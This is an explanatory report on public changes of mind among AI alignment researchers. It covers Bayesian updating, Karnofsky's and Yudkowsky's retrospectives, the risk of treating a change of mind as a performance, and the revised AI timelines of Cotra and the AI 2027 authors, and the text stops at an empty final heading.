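# Public changes of mind and retrospective self-assessments by alignment researchers

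## What is a public change of mind, and what forms does it take?

People who work on AI safety often publish accounts of how their views have changed. A forecaster moves the date by which they expect human-level AI, or a philanthropist explains why he now funds a cause he used to dismiss. A *public update* is a published statement that its author's view, or their confidence in it, has changed. In a *retrospective*, the author judges past beliefs and decisions, either their own or their field's.

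### The field and its forecasts

The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes alignment as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. The work includes training systems to do so, gathering evidence about whether the training worked, and governing the systems accordingly. Researchers disagree about how hard the problem is. Much of their concern is about systems more capable than any they could study when they formed their views, so much of the early argument rested on theory and analogy.

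One number that recurs in the debate is a risk estimate, the probability someone puts on a disaster. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reports how 1,321 AI researchers answered a standard question from a 2023 survey, which asked for the chance that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. A researcher who publicly raises their estimate from 10% to 30% therefore stays well within the range of expert opinion.

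*Timelines* are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, usually given as a probability distribution over dates. That level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Small differences in definition can change a forecast a great deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, notes that the same 2023 survey produced a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Those dates were 13 and 48 years earlier than those researchers had given a year before. Different framings of a single definition can also shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. Someone who switches definitions between two forecasts without saying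 so can therefore appear to have changed their mind when they have not, or can hide a real change.

### Why the debate happens on forums

Much of this discussion takes place on three websites. LessWrong began in 2009 as a group blog about human rationality. The team that runs it launched the Alignment Forum in 2018 as a more selective site for researchers, and the two share a codebase and database. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers.

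The Alignment Forum's founders chose this format deliberately. In their guide for newcomers, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, they argue that immediate publication, voting by readers and easy linking suit a young field better than journals or conferences do. They also hoped the site would become "the archive and library of the field". But the founders of the Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed venue that began inviting papers in 2026, complain that feedback on forums is very uneven and that only the most popular work can count on deep expert review. They explicitly invite negative results, including attempts at formalization that failed for a reason the researcher can state. For most of the field's history, researchers would probably have reported such failures in blog posts.

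Posts on the forums are dated and appear with other people's comments, so a reader can compare what someone now remembers believing with what that person wrote at the time. In this report, *archive check* means a comparison of this kind.

### Credences, medians and modes

A *credence* is a degree of belief stated as a probability. Bayes's rule specifies how a credence should change in response to new evidence.

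Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to the view that AI progress will be fast and 80% to the view that it will be slow. A new system is about to take a difficult programming test. The forecaster thinks it has an 80% chance of passing if the fast view is right, and a 20% chance if the slow view is right. The system passes. The new credence in the fast view is the probability of "fast and pass" divided by the total probability of a pass:

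(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.16 ÷ 0.32 = 50%

Had the system failed, the same calculation would have given 0.04 ÷ 0.68, or about 6%.

The forecaster's move from 20% to 50% involved no mistake, because each number was right given what they knew at the time. A revised forecast therefore need not be an admission of error. Before the test, a careful forecaster's credence should equal the average of the credences they might hold afterwards, weighted by the chance of each result. Here a pass had a 32% chance and a fail 68%, and the weighted average is 20%. Someone who can tell in advance which way the evidence will move their credence should have changed it already.

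Timelines add a further complication because people reduce a whole probability distribution to one date in different ways. The *median forecast* is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance the event will have happened. The *modal forecast* is the single date they think most likely. If someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving next year, 15% the year after, 10% in each of the two years after that, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later decades, their mode is next year. Their median is three years later, because the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until the fourth year. Timelines are often skewed this way because AGI cannot arrive in the past but could be delayed for a very long time.

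The gap between mode and median has caused confusion. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, kept to the lead author's modal year even though his median had already moved to 2028. The Washington Post later compared that old mode with his newer median, which makes his forecast appear to have moved further than it did. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists this among several press errors.

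### Five kinds of statement

Public changes of mind come in at least five kinds, and a reader should ask different things of each.

- A revised forecast. In February 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, wrote that his median for AGI had moved from 2027 to 2028.
- An admitted error of fact or reasoning. In July 2025 his co-author Eli Lifland moved his own median from 2031 to 2033, in part because the team had corrected its forecasting model.
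- An abandoned research agenda, meaning a programme of work that rests on a view of what the alignment problem is and how it could be solved. At the end of 2020 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, reported that its leaders no longer had enough hope in the research push they had begun in 2017 to keep their main efforts there.
- A withdrawn commitment. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitments to pause in its Responsible Scaling Policy.
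- A retrospective on a whole field. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay from January 2025, appears in the index LessWrong's *Postmortems & Retrospectives*.

The boundaries are not sharp, and the hardest one to draw is between a revised forecast and an admitted error. Lifland's record, as described by AI Futures Project, includes examples of both and one that falls in between. A fault in a model is an error from the day of publication, and its builders could have found it without learning anything new about the world. By contrast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is a routine revision and contains no apology. It describes slightly shorter timelines and somewhat greater confidence, after improvements in the modeling and the evidence, as part of the project's plan to update regularly.

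The middle case dates from July 2022. Lifland wrote that he and the crowd of other forecasters had "badly underestimated progress" on two tests of AI ability, one in mathematics and one covering many academic subjects. His median for AGI moved from about 2060 to about 2050. The surprise alone doesn't prove that he reasoned badly, because outcomes that a forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. But Lifland also recalls that he had been discounting short timelines across the board because he thought people drawn to AI safety were biased toward them. If he discounted them too much, he could have avoided some of the surprise. A useful question from LessWrong for such cases is whether the author could have done better by reasoning better with the information available at the time.

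### Changing a belief and changing a policy

LessWrong files these posts under two headings. "Updated Beliefs" covers changes in what someone thinks about the world, including the old belief, the new one and what caused the change. "Postmortems & Retrospectives" covers actions, their outcomes and an assessment of the choices behind them. The division is worth keeping because a person's beliefs and policies can change independently.

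Readers can't safely infer a change of belief from a change of policy, or the reverse, without further evidence, because policy depends not only on beliefs but also on goals, budgets, available options and tolerance for risk. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept identical forecasts and still weigh security against innovation differently. Similarly, a company may withdraw a safety commitment because its rivals never made one, even though its staff think the danger is as great as before. A researcher may come to think the danger is much greater but continue the same project because it is the one they know how to do.

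### A worked example: Karnofsky in 2016

A complete public update has four parts:

1. the old view, ideally with a pointer to where the author stated it at the time;
2. the new view;
3. the stated cause of the change;
4. what the author did differently afterwards.

*Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) contains all four. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, was at the time a leader of the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving. He wrote that he had changed his mind about the risks of advanced AI, about the effective altruism community, and about whether ambitious projects can succeed without regular feedback on their progress. The change on AI risk is the clearest of the three. A longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives the details.

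Karnofsky's old view dated from 2007, when he met supporters of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. He found their ideas interesting, but he gave the most weight to the fact that hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed them. He guessed that experts had strong objections they weren't bothering to voice. His best candidate for such an objection was that future AI might work like a tool that supplies information for people to act on, rather than an agent that pursues its own goals. He explained this at length in a 2012 post, and he names a 2011 document as the best record of what he believed before then.

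By early 2015 he thought the risk was real. He had also concluded that no academic field could be considered the authority on it, so the silence of experts was much weaker evidence than he had supposed.

Karnofsky changed his mind after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began to meet people who worked in machine learning. Their colleagues mostly seemed uninterested in the topic, without having concrete reasons to dismiss it. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, whose message Karnofsky thought was very close to MIRI's. He would have "strongly predicted" that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead it drew a good deal of praise, the AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem, and Karnofsky saw no researcher reply with anything like his tool-agent argument. Reports from a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico settled the matter for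 him. This is close to the invented example above, with a book's reception in place of a programming test. His old theory implied a prediction that failed, so he gave the theory less credence. Little of the change came from new arguments for the danger itself. He did learn more about machine learning, which made the tool approach look harder to achieve, but he ranks this below his new reading of the experts' silence.

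Karnofsky's conduct changed later than his beliefs. In early 2015 he accepted that the risk was real but did not yet know whether to fund work on it, since the attention that had persuaded him might have persuaded other donors too. Over that year Open Philanthropy investigated and then helped fund a call for research proposals, and commissioned a survey of the field. In 2016 he argued publicly that the cause was an outstanding opportunity for philanthropy. He also now gives less weight to a lack of expert endorsement as evidence that an argument is wrong.

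The other two topics fit the four parts less neatly. Karnofsky says that the change in his views on feedback is the hardest to trace, and that the three changes helped cause one another. He gives no credences for any of them, so a reader can see the direction of each change but not its size.

In the longer Open Philanthropy document, he also distinguishes being wrong from being *mistaken*. By "mistaken" he means roughly that he should have, and easily could have, changed his mind sooner, or that he held the old view for bad reasons, such as stubbornness or a wish to avoid low-status company. He readily grants that he was wrong. He writes that he does not feel he was mistaken, but that he knows of no good way to find out.

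## Why do rationalists treat changing one's mind as a virtue, and when does it become a performance?

Rationalists often ask Karnofsky's question, whether they should have changed their minds sooner. They are the people around LessWrong who try to find and correct errors in their own thinking, and they regard a quick, open change of mind as a sign of good character. Critics, including some rationalists, worry that people will start changing their minds in public for the praise.

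### The norm in its own texts

The best-known statement of the norm comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and co-founded MIRI. *The Importance of Saying "Oops"* (2007) starts with the energy company Enron, whose executives never admitted to a large mistake. When a scheme failed, they regretted that such a good idea hadn't worked out and looked for a way to hide the loss. Yudkowsky recalls giving up a cherished belief in a similar spirit, through a long series of grudging concessions, learning as little as possible from each. He thinks he would have moved much faster if he had admitted the whole error at once. In his view, traditional ideas of scientific honesty require people to yield to the evidence eventually, but put too little weight on speed.

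He also anticipates that changing one's mind can become a performance, and tells readers not to "become proud of admitting errors", since it is better to be right the first time.

In *We Change Our Minds Less Often Than We Think* (2007), Yudkowsky drew on research by the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky. They described 24 people choosing between job offers who had estimated how likely they were to take each one. On average they were only 66% confident in their predictions, but 23 of the 24 took the job they had thought more likely. Yudkowsky concluded that people have usually decided by the time they can guess what they will decide. He added that people overrate their own flexibility because they remember the times they changed their minds more easily than the many times they didn't.

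The job study is weak support for such a broad claim because it concerns a choice between two jobs, which is quite different from a belief about the world. Other evidence points the opposite way. In 1990 Vallone, Griffin and colleagues reported that students were about 79% confident in predictions of their own behavior but right about 69% of the time. A commenter on LessWrong's rerun of the post also suggested that people may change their minds more often than they think, because they often come to believe that they always held the new view.

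Julia Galef's book *The Scout Mindset* (2021) brought the norm to a wider audience. Galef, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, contrasts soldiers, who defend a position, with scouts, who want an accurate map. She suggests that people talk about "updating" instead of "admitting a mistake", because revisions are routine and needn't be shameful. Her role models are forecasters who make frequent, small adjustments to their estimates. She also warns that feeling objective proves very little. Better evidence would be, for example, that a person can remember telling an opponent they were right.

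### The argument for the norm

Rationalists argue that beliefs should follow evidence, because a belief that rests on loyalty or habit can be true only by luck. Since new evidence keeps arriving as experiments finish and forecasts can be checked, they conclude that a person whose views never change either was lucky enough to start out right or isn't looking at the evidence.

Suppose someone holds ten unrelated beliefs, each with 80% confidence, and that this confidence is well judged. The chance that all ten are true is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. If evidence eventually settles every question, there is about an 89% chance that this person will have to reverse at least one belief.

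This argument applies to someone's beliefs as a whole, and little follows from it about any single one. A doctor who has believed for thirty years that smoking causes cancer has no reason to reconsider for the sake of appearances. A change of mind also needn't be a reversal. In 2008 the website Edge asked a group of thinkers what they had changed their minds about, and Nick Bostrom answered in terms of credences. He pointed out that someone who learns that evidence they relied on is weak can become less certain without adopting a new view.

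It is still not obvious why changing one's mind should earn praise. In *On the value of changing your mind* (2025), the philosopher Matthew Shields observes that people who respond to evidence are only doing what they ought to do. He thinks the praise makes sense because a change of mind reveals something about a person's motives. A public relations expert can produce arguments and evidence as fluently as an honest inquirer. But when someone abandons a view because of the evidence, and is likely to suffer for it, an ulterior motive becomes much less plausible.

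Shields concludes from this that the ideal thinker must have some false beliefs or bad habits of thought, because otherwise they could never demonstrate their commitment to the truth. This is a reasonable account of what outsiders can know about a person's motives, but it would be a perverse way to award reputations, since someone who changed their mind would outrank someone who had been right all along. Yudkowsky's remark about being right the first time is a useful corrective.

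### Yudkowsky's account of his early errors

In September 2008 Yudkowsky published a series of posts about his own mistakes. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008) he describes how, in 1996, he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion. He became convinced that smarter-than-human intelligence would change the future more than any other technology, and he decided to spend his life creating it. When someone asked how he knew that such an intelligence would be moral, he thought the answer was obvious, because ethical reasoning takes intelligence, so a superintelligence would have to be supremely ethical.

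By 1997 he had a more formal argument, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). He reasoned that if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero and it makes no difference what anyone does. We can therefore ignore this possibility and act as if life has a meaning, even though we don't know what it is. Humans have failed to work it out, so they should build a superintelligence to do it for them.

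Let p be the probability that life has meaning, and let B and N be the values of building and not building the machine if it does. The advantage of building is then

p × (B − N) + (1 − p) × (0 − 0) = p × (B − N)

The second term does vanish, but in the first the young Yudkowsky took for granted that B was larger than N. He assumed that any mind that worked out what was right would feel bound to do it, and overlooked the possibility of a machine that fully understands what people mean by "right" but has no motive to act on it. By his own account, he didn't notice he was making this assumption.

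Yudkowsky took years to correct the error in his theory of morality. According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), he began to study how to give an AI good values around 2000, as a contingency plan in case the theory was wrong. This made it easier to admit a 10% chance that he had been mistaken, and then a 20% chance. He dropped an idea for an open-source AI project, but his strategy otherwise barely changed, and he still wanted to start programming as soon as there was enough money. Looking back, he blames the small steps, because each one gave him time to repair his arguments for the old plan.

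On this evidence, Galef's advice to revise a little at a time carries a risk. But Bayes's rule often requires small revisions, and a person who treats every setback as a revelation will abandon good projects along with bad ones. Separating beliefs from plans resolves most of the conflict. A credence can fall from 90% to 40% in many small steps, but a plan that makes sense only above 50% has to stop once the credence falls below that. Yudkowsky let his plan continue when it should have stopped.

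Yudkowsky stopped in late 2002, when he concluded that his earlier proposals would have been deadly if anyone had carried them out. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) describes that decision. A reader named Cormac commented that Yudkowsky was very open about his failures but still wrote like someone who had never admitted one, and asked how much those failures had lowered his confidence in his current thinking. That question is worth asking of any confession, because an author who has been badly wrong has some reason to expect it to happen again.

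The posts are hard on Yudkowsky, but they also benefit him. In *My Best and Worst Mistake* (2008), he partly redeems his old disbelief in a mathematics of intelligence because it led him to study psychology and neuroanatomy. The series presents his later methods, which he was teaching his readers, as the cure for his earlier mistakes. He also wrote from memory, which he said he didn't trust, and he found his old writings too painful to reread. Others have since consulted the record, including Ben Garfinkel, who cited Yudkowsky's past predictions in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022).

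### How praise invites display

A change of mind can make a person more persuasive. Elise Woodard, in *The Epistemic Significance of Mind-Changing* (2025), imagines two philosophers, Alex and Brisa, who disagree about whether pragmatism is a fruitful approach. Brisa has more reason to reconsider if Alex used to share her doubts than if he had always been in favor, because he has probably thought about the question for longer and taken both sides seriously. Woodard says that this evidence counts for little or nothing if the change was insincere or came from social pressure or opportunism. She also notes that someone could falsely claim to have changed their mind to win trust.

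Outright lying is probably rare, since there are easier ways to get credit for changing one's mind. An author can announce a change on a subject nobody cares about, move toward a view their friends have just adopted, or confess to an error from long ago so that they look wiser than their younger self. Readers do seem to like stories about people changing their minds. LessWrong's collection of posts on updated beliefs includes one from 2023 about the computer scientist Judea Pearl, titled "At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind", which received 148 points. Some of those votes were presumably for its content, so the score is only a rough sign of how much readers value a willingness to change one's mind.

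The economist Bryan Caplan calls himself a "serial apostate", but he is suspicious of conversion stories. In a reasonable one, he writes for Econlib (2017), the person held a plausible belief, noticed a flaw that wasn't obvious, took it to the belief's best defenders and got no good answer. The stories he actually hears tend to involve a silly belief with an obvious flaw, which the person ignored for a while before recognizing it. Many are about falling out with other believers and hardly mention ideas. Caplan concludes that most people who change their minds on important issues do so irrationally. A reader, Philo, replied that dropping an absurd belief is rational, and that the irrational part was holding it in the first place. Philo seems to be right, but either way the conversion gives little reason to trust the convert more.

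In *Self-Congratulatory Rationalism* (2014), the rationalist Chris Hallquist made a related complaint about his own community. He objected that many people on LessWrong saw themselves as paragons of rationality, sometimes for flimsy reasons or none at all, and feared that rationality could degenerate into signaling, or behavior meant to advertise a good quality. He was writing about the community's general self-image, but public changes of mind are an obvious opportunity for such signaling.

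*Where do I most obviously still need to say "oops"?* (2011), a post by Luke Muehlhauser, who led MIRI in the early 2010s, shows how hard it can be to tell performance from openness. Muehlhauser wrote that saying "oops" was the one rationality skill he liked to think he was pretty good at. He said it so often that he had once proposed an abbreviation for "Oops, fixed, thanks". This is close to the pride that Yudkowsky had warned against. But Muehlhauser was also asking readers to tell him where he was still wrong, and he couldn't control their answers.

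### An annual thread and an abandoned project

At the end of 2023 a LessWrong user started a thread called *What did you change your mind about in the last year?* and suggested that people search their old messages before answering, which was sensible because memory is unreliable. Many of the replies were about minor or safe subjects. One person had been vaguely scornful of asymptotics, a branch of mathematics, and now found it useful. Another no longer thought Google was a good place to work, citing "new evidence" without describing it. A third had started to dislike Twitter less, looked into it and gone back to disliking it as much as before. Someone who hadn't heard of ChatGPT in January now expected AI to transform technology, which was a safe opinion by then.

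These admissions all risked little, but they could still be sincere, because an honest list of anyone's changes of mind over a year would consist mostly of small ones. In *The Convergence of Belief Change* (2008), his answer to Edge's question, the mathematician John Allen Paulos similarly compared most of his own changes of mind to switching from one brand to another. He felt that his underlying way of evaluating things had never really changed.

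A few replies went further. One contributor had moved away from the view that AI poses a real existential risk, arguing that the human genome has little room to specify values in detail, so the brain must acquire them by simpler means, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to make their AI systems behave. On LessWrong, this was more likely to start an argument than to win admiration. In a similar thread, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope said he had become much more optimistic about alignment over two weeks and explained why. Asking people to list their updates can therefore bring out serious ones, but readers have to pick them out from the rest.

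Yudkowsky made a bigger change in 2002. He gave up the plan he had organized his work around, and he had to say that he wasn't ready to write code. By his account, researchers working on general AI respected people who had a program, or who at least promised to write one once they had funding, and people lost a lot of status if they admitted that they didn't know how. He also refused to say that he had almost destroyed the world, which would have exaggerated his importance, or that he had never come close because he had no working code, which would have understated his mistake.

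By Shields's standard, Yudkowsky's decision to stop is good evidence of sincerity, though with reservations, since he is the main source for what he lost by it. The decision is stronger evidence than the essays because he stopped in 2002, whereas he published the full confession six years later, for readers who admired confessions.

### Why a partly performed norm can still be useful

Some defenders of the norm accept that people partly perform it. In *Virtue signaling is sometimes the best or the only metric we have* (2022), Holly Elmore argues that most people undervalue good signals of virtue. She imagines the food company Nabisco refusing to test its products for safety because it has nothing to prove. The food might be safe, but customers would no longer have a way to know. Elmore grants that the drawbacks of signals can outweigh their benefits, and that people may start to aim at the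 measure instead of the thing it measures, but she still thinks character is worth measuring.

Public updates can work like those safety tests because they leave a written record. Suppose a researcher writes, mainly to impress people, that an experiment has lowered their credence in a theory from 60% to 20%. They can't easily claim a year later that they had always rejected the theory. Colleagues can ask why they are still working on a project that depends on it, and if the experiment turns out to be flawed, they can ask whether the researcher's credence has gone back up. These checks work whatever the researcher's motives, but they require a specific statement and readers who look it up. A statement like "I've become more humble about this" gives readers almost nothing to check.

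A written statement can also make its author reluctant to change position again. Yudkowsky thought he was slow to correct himself partly because he had an instinct to preserve any position he had publicly argued for. Someone who announces a dramatic conversion has a new public position to preserve, and may find a second reversal more embarrassing than the first. More modest statements reduce this risk. In *Conceding a Point is Not a Slippery Slope*, a Patheos blogger says that when a believer in astrology guesses something correctly, a skeptic should concede that astrology is now marginally more likely to be true. The skeptic can do this without changing their overall view or having to find the next piece of evidence convincing.

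## How have researchers revised their AI timelines in public?

Timelines are easier to check than most beliefs because a forecast includes a milestone, a date and a probability. Two series of revisions are long enough to follow in detail. One is by Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the best-known timelines report of the early 2020s while at Open Philanthropy. The other is by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027.

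### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report forecast *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, then asked when a developer could afford that much. She measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, took about 10^23 FLOP. Nobody knew how many a transformative model would need, so Cotra took several guesses from biology, such as the computing capacity of a human brain or all the computation done by animal brains over the course of evolution, and averaged them, weighting each by its plausibility. She then projected how fast spending on AI would rise, chips would get cheaper and better algorithms would let developers do more with each FLOP. Multiplied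 together, these trends give the growth of *effective compute*. Her median date for when a developer could afford the training was around 2050. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, she explained that transformative AI might arrive before or after that date, but that affordability was a proxy concrete enough to have a median.

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She had previously given a 15% chance by 2036, and now gave 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had come to think that a less capable system would be enough to transform the world, and that developers might be able to train one on short tasks, which takes less computation. AI had also progressed faster than she expected. She listed some reasons for longer timelines too, including regulation and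 the huge investment required. Because she had lowered her estimate of the capability needed, part of the shift in her median would have happened even if AI had advanced exactly as she expected.

### Which parameter failed

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that most of Cotra's report has held up well. AI has improved largely because developers used more computation, and Cotra came close on both spending and chip prices. Her big error was assuming that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when later data from the research group Epoch AI put the figure at about 200%. A few of her smaller errors were also underestimates. Overall, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

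A difference like this compounds. Alexander puts the distance to be crossed at about twelve orders of magnitude. At a constant rate of growth, the time needed is:

12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years

12 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years

Counting from 2020, the first rate leads to about 2042 and the second to about 2032. John Crox got a similar result from a more careful calculation in 2025, when he put Epoch's numbers into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model and the date moved from 2043 to 2030.

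Cotra's 30% came mainly from one paper, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The requirement had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. Cotra suspected that narrow benchmarks like this one exaggerate progress, so she assumed that efficiency would double only every two and a half years. According to Alexander, later research showed that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet, so her cautious adjustment made the estimate worse.

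Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on the doubling period than on any other main part of the model. In the 2022 comments on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, a reader asked if she still believed in the two-and-a-half-year doubling, since newer data suggested one year. This estimate caused the most error in her forecast, but it wasn't among the main reasons she gave for changing the forecast.

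Critics had mostly attacked the biological guesses, which turned out to matter little. Alexander says the forecast barely changes if one keeps only the most plausible anchor, a human brain working on tasks of hours to days. He gives more credit to the blogger nostalgebraist, who noticed that such an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses, and to Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organization Apollo Research. Hobbhahn objected that Cotra had entered key quantities as single numbers instead of distributions, which made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the median forecast of early 2026.

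### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra now works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In January 2026 she scored her predictions for 2025 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue.

On 14 January Cotra published forecasts for 2026. One was about METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert takes to do the software tasks that a model completes about half the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for a recent acceleration and chose a median of 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles.

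Cotra abandoned her forecast for December 2026 seven weeks after making it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she reported that METR had estimated the time horizon of the newly released Opus 4.6, meaning the length of task it can complete about half the time, at about 12 hours. If that was right, her median forecast allowed for only one more doubling in the next ten months. She now guessed that the time horizon would pass 100 hours by December, which would take about three doublings.

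The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. In the same Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra therefore pointed out that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, at least some of the time. She also suggested that time horizons might soon stop meaning much, because most year-long projects are collections of shorter tasks, and a system that can reliably do two weeks of work might manage much bigger projects by dividing them up. She doubted that this would work completely, since people on large projects benefit from understanding the whole.

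She kept one of her January forecasts, a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development (R&D) by the end of 2026. Other forecasters had told her this was a bit high, but after Opus 4.6 it seemed about right to her again.

| Date of forecast | Median for transformative AI | Best guess for time horizon at end of 2026 | Chance of fully automated AI R&D by end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
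| 2020 | about 2050 | – | – |
| August 2022 | about 2040 | – | – |
| 14 January 2026 | – | 24 hours | 10% |
| 5 March 2026 | – | over 100 hours | 10% |

### The authors of AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published a history of their own forecasts, but the early entries are not all directly stated forecasts of AGI. AI Futures Project puts Kokotajlo's median for AGI at about 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020. Lifland inferred these medians from probabilities Kokotajlo had entered on the forecasting site Metaculus. The next entry, 2030, comes from a statement about a "point of no return", which may not coincide with AGI. Lifland's first entry, 2060, was a forecast of transformative AI.

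The table below begins in 2024 to avoid mixing these milestones. The project now defines AGI as *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI), an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An earlier milestone, *Automated Coder*, is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. All dates are medians.

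| Date of forecast | AGI, Kokotajlo | AGI, Lifland | Automated Coder, Kokotajlo | Automated Coder, Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | – | – |
| Turn of 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 | – | – |
| April 2025 (AI 2027 appears) | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| Turn of 2025–26 | December 2030 | January 2035 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
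| April 2026 | about mid 2029 | about mid 2033 | mid 2028 | mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | – | – | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The team also had a practical reason to keep AI 2027's original dates when Kokotajlo's median moved. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalls that shifting the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting.

**Longer timelines in 2025.** The team published two versions of a timelines model with AI 2027. Their median dates for a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger milestone than Automated Coder, were 2027 and 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, partly because he thought the model might be confused or leave something out. The team did have to correct it within months.

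On 31 December 2025 the project released a replacement model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. In its three stages, AI automates coding, then research taste (judgment about which experiments are worth running), and finally improves itself in an intelligence explosion. Lifland had already moved his AGI median to 2035 because of the model's early results. His date for Automated Coder was still about a year and a half later than the model's, and his date for AGI was a year and a half earlier, because he thought the model made the later stages too slow.

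AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave several reasons for reversing direction and shortening its timelines. METR had revised its set of tasks, and new models had continued the fast trend since 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland now estimated 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

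The last of these changes reflects a new opinion about what the milestone requires. Cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at Kokotajlo's new rate. His median moved by roughly a year and a half, so in a simple extrapolation the new opinion accounts for about a third of the move.

In August the team added two methods that don't depend on time horizons. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue and the other extrapolates *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* includes a simple version of the uplift method. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2x, that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20x, and that uplift minus one was doubling every five months. It therefore had to grow from 1 to 19:

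log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

This simple calculation gives May 2028. The project's full model, in which progress speeds up as AI does more of the work, gave Kokotajlo an earlier date. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months, but Kokotajlo had chosen five months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. With the shorter doubling time, the simple calculation would have given November 2027.

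The medians can also make these forecasts look more precise than they are. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. His median had moved by about half a year since April, which is small compared with that range. The team also clarified in August that its dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier forecasts were ambiguous about this, so the last row of the table may not be strictly comparable with the others.

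### Grading the scenario

AI 2027 contained specific predictions for 2025, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own forecasts the following February in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that the quantities they had forecast were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. If progress continued at that 65% pace, the scenario's year-long jump from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

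The grade depends on how one combines the predictions. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category, because almost half of the predictions were about computing power. They were grading their own work, so it is mildly reassuring that they chose a method that gives a lower grade.

A critic at the newsletter Second Thoughts thought even 65% was generous. By the authors' own estimate, AI was providing only 17% of the predicted uplift, and the better scores came largely from benchmarks and data centers. One of the authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the forecast. The critic had a point, because uplift is closer to what drives the scenario than benchmark scores are. But as more data came in, the overall grade rose to about 75% in July and 70–90% in August.

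### Greenblatt on software tasks

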